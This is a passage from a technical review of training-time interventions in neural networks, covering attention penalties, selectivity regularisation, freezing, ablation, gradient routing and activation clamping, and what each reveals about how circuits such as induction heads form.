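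This seems the most serious confound, because losing local attention could lower grammar scores by itself. BLiMP sentences are short, so the words that decide whether a sentence is grammatical tend to be close together. A network that had trouble attending to nearby words would do badly on these sentences even if SAS played no special role. Losing local attention could also explain the matched-loss comparison above, since it would damage grammar in particular and not only slow learning. To separate this effect from that of suppressing SAS, an experimenter would need a sham penalty on attention between syntactically unrelated words at the same distances.

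Another weakness is that Chen and colleagues relied on spaCy, an automatic parser, to label the links in their training text. Where the parser is wrong, the penalty acts on an unrelated pair of words and misses the real link. Random errors would only weaken the suppression evenly, but parsers are more likely to fail on unusual or complicated sentences, so suppression may have been weakest for the constructions that most need grammatical analysis. They also measured UAS against the output of a different parser, and the two parsers may disagree about some links.

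It is also unclear whether all the networks were trained on the same text. The training data consisted of English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of books, but Chen and colleagues mention parsing only Wikipedia. If they trained the penalised networks on both sources and applied the penalty only to Wikipedia, the networks could have learned SAS from the books without penalty. If they trained the penalised networks on Wikipedia alone, part of the difference from ordinary BERT could come from the missing books.

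Comparing the suppressed network with the promoted one largely avoids this problem, since training either one required parsed text and both were presumably trained on the same material. Their BLiMP scores at 300,000 steps differed by 0.15, slightly more than the gap between the suppressed and ordinary networks. The missing books are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the suppressed network's poor grammar.

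Aoyama and Wilcox's comparison is cleaner in this respect because they computed the penalty on the same examples as the prediction loss. They used a two-layer GPT-2 model with eight heads in each layer and tried λ = 0.001 and λ = 0.01. UAS jumped between 16 and 64 million tokens in the ordinary model but hardly rose at any point under the stronger penalty. After 64 million tokens, the ordinary model had the highest BLiMP scores and the strongly penalised model had the lowest.

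The effect on grammar also appears in a much smaller model that predicts the next word instead of filling in hidden ones, which is reassuring. However, a stronger penalty also takes more attention away from nearby words, so we would expect the same ordering of scores whether SAS or local attention supports grammar. Aoyama and Wilcox also relied on spaCy for their labels.

Chen and colleagues address the general possibility that an intervention also affects some other, entangled factor. They say the usual remedy is to intervene as narrowly as possible. Since their penalty targets syntactic structure, they expect its effects to come from changes in how the network represents syntax. They also varied when SAS appeared by switching off the penalty part-way through some runs, and the network's grammar consistently improved after SAS appeared.

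The argument from narrow targeting is not convincing, because it assumes the penalty is narrow, which is the point in dispute. The argument from timing is better, because it makes it unlikely that grammar improves on a fixed schedule regardless of SAS. But switching off the penalty frees local attention and SAS at the same time, so we cannot tell from the order of events which of them the network needed.

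### Penalising class-selective neurons

The penalty that Leavitt and Morcos applied to image classifiers has the same form, but they went further in checking what the network did in response. In their convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, each "neuron" was a feature map, a unit that looks for one pattern across the whole image. They averaged its activation over the image and then over all images in a class. The class selectivity index (SI) compares the class with the highest average to the rest:

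SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_max + μ_rest + ε)

Here μ_max is the average response to the class that activates the neuron most, μ_rest is the average response to all other classes, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average response of 0.8 to dogs and 0.2 to everything else has an SI of 0.6. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

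They then subtracted the network's average selectivity, multiplied by a constant α, from the ordinary classification loss:

loss = classification loss − α × mean SI

A negative α penalises selectivity, and a positive α rewards it. (This α is unrelated to attention.) The loss term averages selectivity within each layer and then across layers, so that layers with many neurons do not dominate. Leavitt and Morcos left out the output layer because it has to be class-selective for the network to classify anything.

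They trained 20 networks with different seeds at each setting. They used Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small images, for ResNet18, and CIFAR10, which has ten classes, for ResNet20 and a version of VGG16. The table shows how test accuracy changed with lower selectivity.

| Network | Reduction in mean SI | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
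| ResNet18 | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20 | By a factor of about 20 | Fell by about 2 percentage points |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 5 | Fell by 0.5 points |
| VGG16 | By a factor of 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

The networks could evidently learn to classify images with far less selectivity than they normally develop. The improvement in ResNet18 is harder to interpret, because an extra loss term can improve accuracy on new images just by limiting how closely the network fits its training images. Reversing the term's sign, so that it promotes selectivity, partly tests this explanation. ResNet18 got worse at even the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and its accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. At a strength of 2, suppressing selectivity gave about 6% higher accuracy than promoting it. The term's direction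 clearly mattered in ResNet18, whereas BERT's prediction loss rose in both directions.

In ResNet20, promoting selectivity with a larger positive α left more neurons "dead", meaning that they had stopped responding to any image. Having fewer working neurons might by itself lower accuracy. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with a different activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), which eliminated the dead neurons. Accuracy still collapsed, so dead neurons were not the main cause.

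The term also affected learning speed. An ordinary ResNet18 took about 35 passes through the training images to reach 95% of its best accuracy, while networks with α between −2 and 1 took up to 51. Leavitt and Morcos reduced the size of the weight updates after passes 35 and 50, so the slowest of these networks seem to have needed one more reduction to catch up. Each result in the table comes from the pass where that network did best on a separate set of validation images, so a delay of this size should have little effect on the comparison. Comparing the networks after 40 passes might well have led to a different conclusion.

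### Selectivity spread over combinations of neurons

A low SI for every neuron does not prove that the network has lost selectivity. Suppose one neuron responds 0.6 to cats and 0.4 to dogs, and another responds 0.4 to cats and 0.6 to dogs. Each has an SI of only 0.2. But three times the first response minus twice the second gives 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, which is perfectly selective. Later layers routinely compute weighted sums like this, so the network could satisfy the penalty without changing what information it uses.

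The network could also lower the SI more simply, by adding a constant to a neuron's responses. Adding 1 to both responses of the dog neuron above changes them from 0.8 and 0.2 to 1.8 and 1.2, which lowers its SI from 0.6 to 0.2. The difference between the responses stays the same, and the next layer can subtract the constant.

Leavitt and Morcos tested for such changes with canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds weighted combinations of neurons in one network that match combinations in another as closely as possible. If one network's activations are a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's, the CCA distance between them is zero. Networks trained with different seeds always differ somewhat, so Leavitt and Morcos needed a benchmark.

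They compared the 190 pairwise distances among the 20 suppressed networks at each setting with the 400 distances between suppressed and ordinary networks. If the penalty had only moved selectivity into combinations of neurons, the two sets of distances should have been similar. Instead, suppressed networks were significantly further from ordinary ones than from each other at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and all but the weakest in ResNet18. The difference grew as the penalty became stronger.

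That rules out a mere rearrangement, but CCA measures differences of every kind, so the networks might differ in some way that has little to do with classes. The benchmark also contains only suppressed networks, so the mixed pairs could look further apart just because ordinary networks vary more among themselves.

In their other test, Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity directly. For each layer, they searched for the set of weighted combinations with the highest possible SI, then measured those combinations on new images. They shifted each combination's responses so that the lowest was zero, which removed any constant the network had added. The highest selectivity they could recover fell as the penalty became stronger. Much of the selectivity that a weighted sum could recover had therefore gone. The test would miss a more complicated code, in which a class corresponds to a pattern of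 responses that no single weighted sum can pick out.

In both ResNets, the last two convolutional layers were an exception, with about the same recoverable selectivity however strong the penalty was. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that being so close to the output layer may have counteracted the penalty. This makes sense because the output layer uses weighted sums to tell the classes apart, so an accurate classifier has to make its classes recoverable in this way just before the output, whatever its individual neurons look like. Leavitt and Morcos's statement that the penalty reduces selectivity in every combination of neurons is therefore too strong for the end of the network. Their narrower conclusion, that individual neurons need not be very selective, still holds.

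The equivalent question about SAS is more pressing, because the maximum in the SAS penalty means that a network incurs little penalty for grammatical attention spread over many heads. UAS would largely miss this attention, since it uses only one head per grammatical relation. An experimenter could instead fit a weighted combination of all the heads to predict each word's parent, and test it on new sentences in the suppressed, ordinary and untrained networks. The untrained network is needed because a fitted combination can pick up some grammar from word order alone. If the suppressed network scored close to the ordinary one, the penalty would mainly have spread the structure out. A score close to the untrained network's would be much better evidence that the penalty had removed grammatical attention, though the suppressed BERT's BLiMP score of 0.62 means that the network must still have some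 knowledge of grammar.

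## Ablating or freezing components during training

A penalty discourages a structure wherever it forms but cannot guarantee that it is gone. Setting an attention head's output to zero at every training step guarantees that the head contributes nothing, but another head may develop the same structure. Freezing a component guarantees even less, because the component still computes. In two sets of experiments, transformers formed attention patterns like those of induction heads even though the weights that determine attention stayed at their random initial values.

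### Four operations on one component

A simple component receives a number *x*, multiplies it by a weight *w* and adds the result to *x*, so the next layer receives h = x + wx. Real components handle vectors, but their gradients behave the same way. Suppose *x* is 2, *w* has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, and the gradient of the loss with respect to *h* is 1 in every case. The gradient for *w* is *x*. The gradient for *x*, which tells earlier layers how to change, is 1 + w, where the 1 comes from the direct path and the *w* from the path through the component.

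| Operation | Component's output | h | Gradient applied to w | Gradient reaching x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Zero the output | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Replace the output with a stored mean of 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Freeze w at initialisation | 0.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Freeze w at the current checkpoint | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Zeroing a component blocks the path through it in both the forward and backward passes. Its weights get no gradient, and earlier layers don't learn to produce useful inputs for it, so the rest of the network develops as if the component did not exist. Singh and colleagues used zeroing to train their matching network with a single second-layer head. If the zeroing later stops, the component has to start learning more or less from scratch.

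Replacing the output with its mean over many inputs also blocks both gradients, but later layers receive a constant, which they can easily absorb into their own constant terms. An untrained head's mean output is usually small, so doing this from the first step is nearly the same as zeroing. The two differ more when the replacement starts mid-training, after later layers have adapted to a certain average input. The mean also has to be stored as a fixed value. If the software recalculates it from the current weights and lets gradients through, the component can still learn through its mean.

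Freezing a component at initialisation fixes its weights, but its output can still change during training. Earlier layers receive gradients through the component, so they can learn to produce inputs that make its random weights useful.

Freezing a component at a later checkpoint preserves whatever it has learned by then, so this can stop a structure from developing further but can't show what happens without it. It is better suited to finding out when a component became useful. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) describes such an experiment on a one-layer transformer. Every 50 training steps, the experimenters copy the network, freeze the copy's attention weights and train only its MLP, the small network that processes each token separately after attention. How well each copy then memorises its training sequences indicates how much the attention weights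 learned by that step help the MLP.

### Another head can take over

An experimenter who ablates a head from the start of training has to choose it before it has a role. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves a theorem that suggests this choice is difficult. In its simplified model, each of three heads can learn any of three features, and the network adds up their contributions. When the weights start small and random, gradient descent concentrates each feature in one head, and the starting weights determine which one. The theorem only covers training with all three heads working, but if an experimenter removed the head that would have learned a feature before training, one of the other two would presumably learn it instead.

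A structure may also be spread over several heads. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) includes a two-layer network with four heads in each layer. One first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behaviour. To suppress induction in this network, an experimenter would probably have to switch off the whole second layer of attention, which would remove much more than induction.

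### Three numbers behind an induction head

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual experiment by keeping the structure and ablating everything else.

Their network takes as input *N* item-label pairs followed by one of the items again, and has to output that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors of length *D*, so there is nothing to memorise. The network has two layers with one attention head each, a final linear layer and no MLPs. Each attention layer concatenates its output with its input instead of adding them, which keeps different kinds of information separate. This gives 28*D*² weights, or 28,672 when *D* is 32.

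Muşat and colleagues prove that training can move these weights in only 19 directions. The proof assumes that every weight starts at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that the data favour no direction in space. They call the network's position along each direction a pseudo-parameter. Only three of the 19 became large, and together they make up an induction head. Call them *a*, *b* and *c*:

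- In the first layer, *a* makes each label attend to the item before it.
- In the second layer, *b* makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- In the output layer, *c* copies that label into the answer.

They then trained the network again with the other 16 pseudo-parameters held at zero. The induction head emerged on almost the same schedule, if anything slightly earlier, so in this network it did not need the other 16 in order to form. The slight speedup might mean that the 16 normally slow the head's formation by reducing the same errors.

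With only *a*, *b* and *c* free to learn, Muşat and colleagues could also work out how long the head takes to form. At first, both layers of attention average over all the positions available to them. The correct label is one of 2*N* vectors in that average, so copying the average to the output helps slightly, and *c* grows first, in a time proportional to *N*. *b* receives a useful gradient only after *c* has grown, and *a* comes last. Both take a time proportional to *N*², so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time needed to form the complete head. This proof also assumes that the final item always repeats the last item in the list.

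Their equations suggest how the network might compensate if someone ablated part of the head instead. The final item's attention to the correct label is

attention = s ÷ (s + 2N − 1), where s = exp(b × e^a ÷ (e^a + 2N − 2))

With eight pairs, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4.4 give the correct label 0.79 of the attention. If *a* stays at zero, *b* = 60 gives it 0.78. An untrained first layer still leaves a faint trace of the last item in its label, which a large enough *b* can amplify. Blocking the first step of the circuit would therefore slow this network down without making the task impossible. It would be harder to compensate if the final item could repeat any item in the list, because tokens after the correct label would carry traces of that item too.

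The ablation experiment is good evidence that an induction head can form unaided, but weak evidence that one does so in a language model. Muşat and colleagues did find the same three patterns in the weights of a more standard transformer, which started from random weights and added each layer's output to its input. But that transformer still had one head per layer and no MLPs, and its task required induction. An ordinary network doesn't start at zero, so it has no list of 19 directions from which to remove 16. Its heads can also share the work of induction, and training on ordinary text rewards many other skills that might help or hinder induction.

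### Freezing attention at its random start

An attention head uses one weight matrix to turn the current token into a query vector and another to turn each available token into a key vector. The match between the query and each key gives an attention logit, and these logits determine where the head attends. A third matrix produces the values, which carry the information that the head passes on.

*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares an ordinary transformer with three restricted ones. Frozen-QK keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. Frozen-MLP does the same to the MLPs. MixiT replaces attention with a fixed random mixture of positions, so it mixes positions the same way for every input. Dong and colleagues tuned the training settings separately for each design.

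| Test | Ordinary | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a value from up to 30 pairs | 100% | 100% | 97% | 11% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 100% | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| Memorising random associations | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 99% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Judging whether a review is positive | 91% | – | 91% | 93% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
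| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The first two tests require induction heads, and Frozen-QK developed them. Its first layer learned to attend to the previous token and its second to the token it had to retrieve. This was possible because attention logits depend on the incoming vectors as well as the frozen matrices, and the network could still change those vectors. Freezing query and key weights will therefore probably not prevent induction heads from forming. It still hurt performance, since Frozen-QK's accuracy fell sooner than the ordinary network's as the number of pairs grew.

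Dong and colleagues describe Frozen-QK as competitive at language modelling. That is fair for the web text, but the gap of 0.29 on Wikipedia is larger than the 0.21 increase in BERT's loss from suppressing SAS.

MixiT suppresses induction heads much better, because its fixed attention pattern can't change according to where a matching token appears. Its good scores on addition and reviews suggest that those tasks need little or no input-dependent attention. Its high loss on ordinary text is harder to attribute to missing induction heads, because a fixed pattern also rules out every other kind of input-dependent attention, including SAS, and MixiT needed a different way of encoding word positions.

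### Training only the embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze every attention head and MLP at its random initial weights. They trained only the embeddings, which turn tokens and their positions into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns the final vectors into predictions.

With two layers and vectors of length 1,024, these networks reached a median accuracy of 100% over ten random starts on modular addition, ten-digit addition, retrieval and checking whether brackets balance. On the retrieval task, two heads showed an induction-like pattern, in which values attended to their markers in the first layer and the query attended to the right value in the second. Zhong and Andreas argue that the trained embeddings steer activations into a small set of directions in which the random network already computes what the task needs.

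A wide network contains more such directions. When Zhong and Andreas cut the vector length to 16, the random network's accuracy on modular addition fell to 1.3%, while a fully trained network of that size still scored 97.2%.

Random networks did much less well at memorisation. With vectors of length 128, a random network learned 4.5% of a set of arbitrary associations, while a fully trained one learned 80.5%. Random networks were also worse at language modelling. On simple children's stories, a random network with about 10 million trainable weights reached a loss of 2.64, roughly the same as a fully trained network with 0.7 million. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

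These results make a frozen random network hard to interpret as a control. If a capability survives freezing, the network may have learned it without the structure, or it may be using a version of the structure present in the random weights. The experimenter has to measure the structure in the frozen network to tell which. Zeroing a component avoids this problem because it leaves no random computation for the rest of the network to use.

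### Masking gradients by type of data

A network can also freeze its weights for some training examples and not for others. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing how gradients travel back from the loss. For an operation *v* whose output feeds later operations *u*, the routed gradient is

gradient(v) = Σ_u m(v, u) × gradient(u) × ∂u/∂v

The mask *m* depends on the training example. Setting it to 1 everywhere gives ordinary training, and setting it to 0 on a path blocks the example's gradients along that path. The forward pass doesn't change, so the network still uses all its components to make the prediction.

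Cloud and colleagues added spare neurons to a transformer with 28 million weights and trained it on children's stories. They routed learning from stories about forests and trees, a fifth of the total, towards the spare neurons. Then they deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the network on the other stories. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed the topic more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. It also raised the loss on the other stories, and the increase grew with the amount of data routed.

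A mask can affect how a model represents data the mask was not applied to. When Cloud and colleagues routed the single word "California" to one dimension of a larger model, that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Texas and other states. They call this absorption, and suggest that once a region has learned a useful feature, it helps with related examples too, so training pushes the rest of the network less strongly to learn the same feature. Absorption helps with removing a topic when the labels are incomplete, but in a suppression experiment the mask may also move features that the experimenter wanted to leave alone.

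*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter. Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, which also disturbs other weights' gradients. The weights leading out of a masked neuron can still change, because their gradients don't pass through it. Shilov and colleagues instead calculated all gradients normally, then discarded those for the protected weights. They also switched off the designated region whenever the network trained on text labelled as unrelated to the unwanted topic.

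Switching the region off matters when masking is used for suppression. With gradient masks alone, the whole network can use the region throughout training, so deleting it at the end is close to an ordinary test-time ablation. If the region is off during other examples, the remaining weights must learn from those examples without it. None of these experiments targeted a measured structure such as an induction head, but a researcher could try routing repeated sequences to chosen heads in the same way.

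Shilov and colleagues used their method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They estimate that it slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, give each unwanted topic its own small module and measure the slowdown with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.94 means the model ended with the loss an ordinary model had reached after 94% of its training. On children's stories, their method scored 0.94 for the topics they meant to keep, and training without the unwanted stories scored 0.96. Most of the small slowdown therefore came from removing data rather than from the masks.

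Suppression was far from complete in that experiment. When stories about deadlines were the removed topic, the compute ratio was still 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model that had never trained on them. A model can learn from other stories most of what it needs to predict one about a deadline. The freeze was also deliberately partial, because the shared weights still learned from 30% of the batches on unwanted topics.

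### Capacity, scale and the optimiser

Freezing or removing weights leaves fewer to store what the network learns, so performance may fall for lack of capacity whatever structure those weights would have formed. The memorisation test of Dong and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this effect. The ordinary network stored 2.98 bits per trainable weight. Frozen-MLP had half as many trainable weights, so at the same rate it should have memorised about 50% of the associations, but it managed 19%. Frozen-QK should have memorised about 91% and managed 69%. Lost capacity explains only part of either drop, and the MLPs evidently do more for memorisation than their number of weights would suggest. (One sentence of the paper swaps the storage figures for the two frozen networks, but they match the accuracies only as its table gives them.)

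Ablation also changes the scale of activations. Transformers usually rescale the vector entering each component to a standard size. Suppose two heads contribute vectors at right angles, with lengths 3 and 4, so their sum has length 5. After rescaling the sum to length 1, the first head's contribution has length 0.6. If the experimenter zeroes the second head, the first head's contribution rises to 1, even though its own output hasn't changed. A network ablated from the first step can adjust to this as it learns, but one ablated mid-training undergoes the change abruptly.

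Frozen random layers have a different problem of scale. The vectors for different tokens become more alike as they pass through many such layers. Dong and colleagues tested Zhong and Andreas's design on ten-digit addition and found that accuracy fell from 100% with two layers to 24% with eight. MixiT, whose random mixing they had designed to prevent this, stayed at 100%. MixiT also trains its MLPs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixing, but it does mean that a deep frozen network can fail because the signal has degraded and not because a structure is missing.

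Masking can also shrink the total update. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) masks gradients in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. When an example shows the unwanted behaviour, the method blocks the gradient to one set of weights and doubles it for the other, to keep the total update roughly the same size. How well doubling works depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

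Setting a weight's gradient to zero does not fully freeze it under AdamW, a common optimiser for transformers. AdamW keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second to set the size of each step. Doubling a weight's gradient at every step would therefore change almost nothing. After the gradient is set to zero, the old average keeps moving the weight, under the usual settings by the equivalent of about nine more steps. AdamW also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, which is called weight decay and matters more in a long run. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.01, which Muşat and colleagues used for their standard transformer, a weight with no gradient would shrink to 37% of its size over 100,000 steps, so a head frozen at random weights would slowly approach a zeroed one.

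Removing frozen weights from the optimiser prevents both effects. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, give each set of weights its own AdamW optimiser, which makes removing them easier.

The optimiser can also make updates too large just after release. After several thousand steps of zero gradients, its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient are both close to zero, and the average of squares grows back more slowly. If a steady gradient returns, the first update is about three times the normal size, and within about a dozen steps updates reach more than six times the normal size. These large updates may partly explain why a structure forms quickly just after release. Resetting both averages for those weights at release, and restarting AdamW's bias correction, prevents this.

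## Clamping parts of a circuit during training

Clamping fixes a component's activations during training, which gives the experimenter more choice than ablation or freezing. It can make an attention head attend to the previous token from the first training step, or prevent the head from ever doing so. Supplying part of a circuit is often as informative as blocking it, because the change in learning speed suggests how much the need to learn that part was delaying the rest of the circuit.

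### Inserting activations at every training step

Singh and colleagues' software uses a cache and a mask, each with one entry for every activation in the network. The cache holds replacement values, and the mask marks which activations to replace. During each forward pass, the software replaces each marked activation with its cached value, and later layers use that value as if the network had computed it.

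During training, gradients flow through the clamped network. Suppose an experimenter clamps a head's attention weights over three tokens to (0, 1, 0). The head then outputs information from the second token only, and its value and output weights still get gradients. Its query and key weights get none, because they no longer affect the output.

The cached values can differ between inputs, which is essential for clamping an induction head because the position it must attend to depends on where the matching token appears. The software can also run the network once to fill the cache and a second time to use it.

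### Five computations in an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues applied the method to their matching task, in which the network is given two labelled pictures and must label a third. The pictures were handwritten characters from 50 classes, one picture per class. Each sequence paired its characters with labels chosen at random from a set of five, so the network couldn't memorise a label for each character.

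The transformer had two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. It soon learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown, and its accuracy plateaued at 50%. Accuracy later rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed. The network also did well on characters and label pairs it had never seen in training.

In the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the correct answer is 0. Singh and colleagues break the circuit that finds it into five computations:

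1. A first-layer head attends from each token to the one before it.
2. The head copies that earlier token's information forward, so the position of 0 records that A came before it.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the vectors it receives. This is called routing.
4. The second-layer head matches the final A to the record of the first A, and so attends to 0.
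5. The same head copies 0 to the output.

The match operation consists of steps 1, 2 and 4, plus the routing of queries and keys. The copy operation consists of step 5 and the routing of values.

### Why interacting parts learn abruptly

Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which three vectors have to be learned together. A version with three ordinary numbers behaves in much the same way:

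loss = ½(1 − abc)²

gradient on a = −(1 − abc) × bc

Each of the three numbers stands for one part of a circuit, and the circuit works perfectly when their product is 1. Each number starts at 0.1 unless the experimenter clamps it. The last column gives time in arbitrary units, assuming that the unclamped numbers follow the gradient continuously.

| Clamp | Initial size of the gradient on a | Time until abc reaches 0.5 |
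|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01 | 9.1 |
| c = 1 | 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099 | 2.3 |
| b = c = 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.6 |
| c = 0 | 0 | Never |

With no clamp, *a*, *b* and *c* each learn slowly until the other two have grown. Once all three have grown a little, they speed one another up, so the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly. Clamping *c* at 1 shortens the flat period, but *a* and *b* still depend on each other. If *b* is also clamped at 1, *a* no longer depends on the growth of the others, and the loss falls along a smooth exponential curve.

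This gives a way to look for interacting parts in a real network. If a plateau and a sudden drop remain after clamping, the parts still being learned probably depend on one another. If the curve is smooth, there may be only one part left. But two parts can also produce a smooth curve if one has a head start. For example, with *c* clamped at 1 and *b* starting at 0.9, there is no plateau even though *a* and *b* are both still being learned.

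The last row of the table matters most for suppression. The gradients on *a* and *b* both contain a factor of *c*, so clamping *c* at 0 also stops *a* and *b* from learning. Clamping off one part of a circuit may therefore keep the whole circuit from forming, so an experimenter can't attribute the lost capability to the clamped part alone. In a real network, the other parts may still form if they are useful for something else. For example, a previous-token head can serve several induction heads.

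### Why fixed weights make a poor clamp

One way to supply a ready-made first layer is to copy its weights from a trained network and freeze them. Singh and colleagues tried this with first layers from three networks trained from different seeds. They put each one beneath the same untrained second layer, whose starting weights came from one of the three seeds. All three first layers contained previous-token heads, but the second layer learned much faster with the first layer from its own seed.

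This happens because networks can store the same information in different places. One first layer might record "the previous token was A" in the first coordinate of a vector, while another uses the second coordinate. A second layer that happens to read the first coordinate will work well with the former but get nothing from the latter. The first layer from the matching seed had trained alongside a second layer with the same starting weights, so it presumably wrote information where that layer could easily read it. Freezing the first layer's weights therefore supplies that layer, but can also make its output easier or harder for the second layer to read.

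The toy model has a similar problem. Reversing the signs of both *a* and *b* leaves the product unchanged, so a trained network might end with *b* = −1. Clamping *b* at that value in a new network would force *a* to move from 0.1 to −1 instead of 1.

Singh and colleagues therefore clamped activations. Clamping the first layer was awkward because its output is added to its input, so the vector at the position of 0 contains both the label itself and the record that A came before it. The second layer needs the record for matching and the label for copying. To keep them apart, Singh and colleagues ran the second layer twice:

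1. They first gave it "A A 0 B A", in which each of the three middle tokens has been replaced by the one before it. The final A can now match the A in the second position. They stored the resulting attention pattern.
2. They then gave it the original "A 0 B 1 A" and imposed the stored pattern. The second position now contains 0, so the head picks up the correct label.

The second layer still has to learn to match and copy, but it no longer has to separate two pieces of information from a single vector. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task somewhat easier. Some of the speed-up may therefore come from separating the information rather than from having a working first layer.

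### The clamping series

For the main series of experiments, Singh and colleagues used only the second-layer head that had become the strongest in ordinary training. They supplied different parts of the circuit from the first training step.

| Supplied ready-made | Left to learn | Learning curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 200,000 iterations |
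| Attention to the previous token | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar to the unclamped curve |
| The full first layer | Steps 3 to 5 | Plateau, then a transition lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copy operation | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a transition lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Match operation | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |
| First layer and copy operation | Matching in the second layer | Close to smooth |

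(The "iterations" are probably individual sequences and not training steps. The paper describes a standard run as a million sequences, which is only about 31,000 steps at 32 sequences per step.)

Singh and colleagues conclude that three interacting subcircuits produce the abrupt transition. Subcircuit A is the first layer, which attends to the previous token and copies it forward. Subcircuit B matches queries to keys in the second layer, and subcircuit C copies the label to the output. The importance of C was the main surprise, because earlier research had concentrated on matching and often assumed that copying was easy.

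The evidence is better for B and C than for A. Supplying the match operation leaves only C to learn, and supplying the first layer and the copy operation leaves only B. Both produce smooth or nearly smooth curves. No run in the series supplies B and C and leaves only A, so the series doesn't show whether the two steps in the first layer form a single unit. Supplying attention to the previous token barely helps by itself, which suggests that learning where to attend isn't the main obstacle in that layer.

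Singh and colleagues report that the division into subcircuits held across five seeds, and that it would have been hard to find from the checkpoints of an ordinary run. When they gave each checkpoint a perfect match pattern to test how well it could copy, copying still seemed to emerge abruptly. In an ordinary run, copying has to develop alongside an unfinished match operation, so its progress reflects the interaction between the two. Clamping removes that interaction throughout training. Each clamped training step takes about three times as much compute as a checkpoint test, because it includes a backward pass, but clamped networks may need far fewer steps.

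### Explaining delays from more classes or labels

Increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels delayed the formation of induction heads. To find out why, Singh and colleagues trained subcircuits B and C separately on each version of the data.

Adding classes slowed matching, because the network had to make finer distinctions to find the right character, but it didn't slow copying. Adding labels had little effect on matching but slowed copying, because the network had more possible answers to reproduce. When Singh and colleagues supplied only the first layer and let B and C learn together, both changes caused a delay, so the two causes couldn't be separated in that experiment.

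This is the best argument that the subcircuits are more than a convenient way to divide up the circuit, because they account for results that weren't used to identify them. The pattern held for most seeds, although ordinary training was sometimes as fast with 15 labels as with ten. Singh and colleagues suggest that large vocabularies might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates a long way, from a handful of labels to tens of thousands of tokens.

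### What a perfect clamp adds

A clamp can give the network information that it would otherwise have to compute. Building the perfect match pattern requires the correct label, so the clamp gives the network that label directly, and the network only has to learn how to express it at the output. This is much easier than the original task, so we should expect fast learning even if matching was never a bottleneck. The shape of the learning curve is therefore better evidence of a bottleneck than the speed of learning.

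The copy clamp also supplies part of the solution. It uses the head's attention logits for the two labels in the sequence as the network's output and rules out every other label. An untrained network with this clamp guesses between two labels, so it starts at the plateau, with a loss of about 0.69. An unclamped network starts by guessing among five labels, with a loss of about 1.61.

Clamping a head can also stop it from doing something useful. Clamping most sets of first-layer heads to attend to the previous token had little effect, but clamping all eight slowed learning severely. Some of those heads normally help with copying. In a network trained without clamps, Singh and colleagues removed the five first-layer heads that did not attend to the previous token, while preserving the second layer's attention patterns, and accuracy fell to 34%.

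Perfect attention also never occurs in ordinary training, where each part develops alongside other half-formed parts. Singh and colleagues tested weaker clamps by giving one second-layer head an imperfect match pattern and leaving the other heads free. As they lowered the pattern's induction strength towards zero, where the head attends equally to both labels, the smooth curve gradually returned to the usual plateau and drop. This happened because the network built the circuit from the free heads instead of using the clamped one.

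At a strength of −1, the head attended only to the wrong label, and the curve became smooth again. The network had learned to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. With only two candidates, always identifying the wrong label is as informative as always identifying the right one. To suppress such a head, an experimenter should therefore clamp its strength at zero and also prevent other heads from taking over its function.

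Finally, designing these clamps requires a good understanding of the circuit beforehand. Singh and colleagues knew which five computations to look for. If the circuit had contained a sixth that they didn't know about, they would not have designed a clamp to isolate it.

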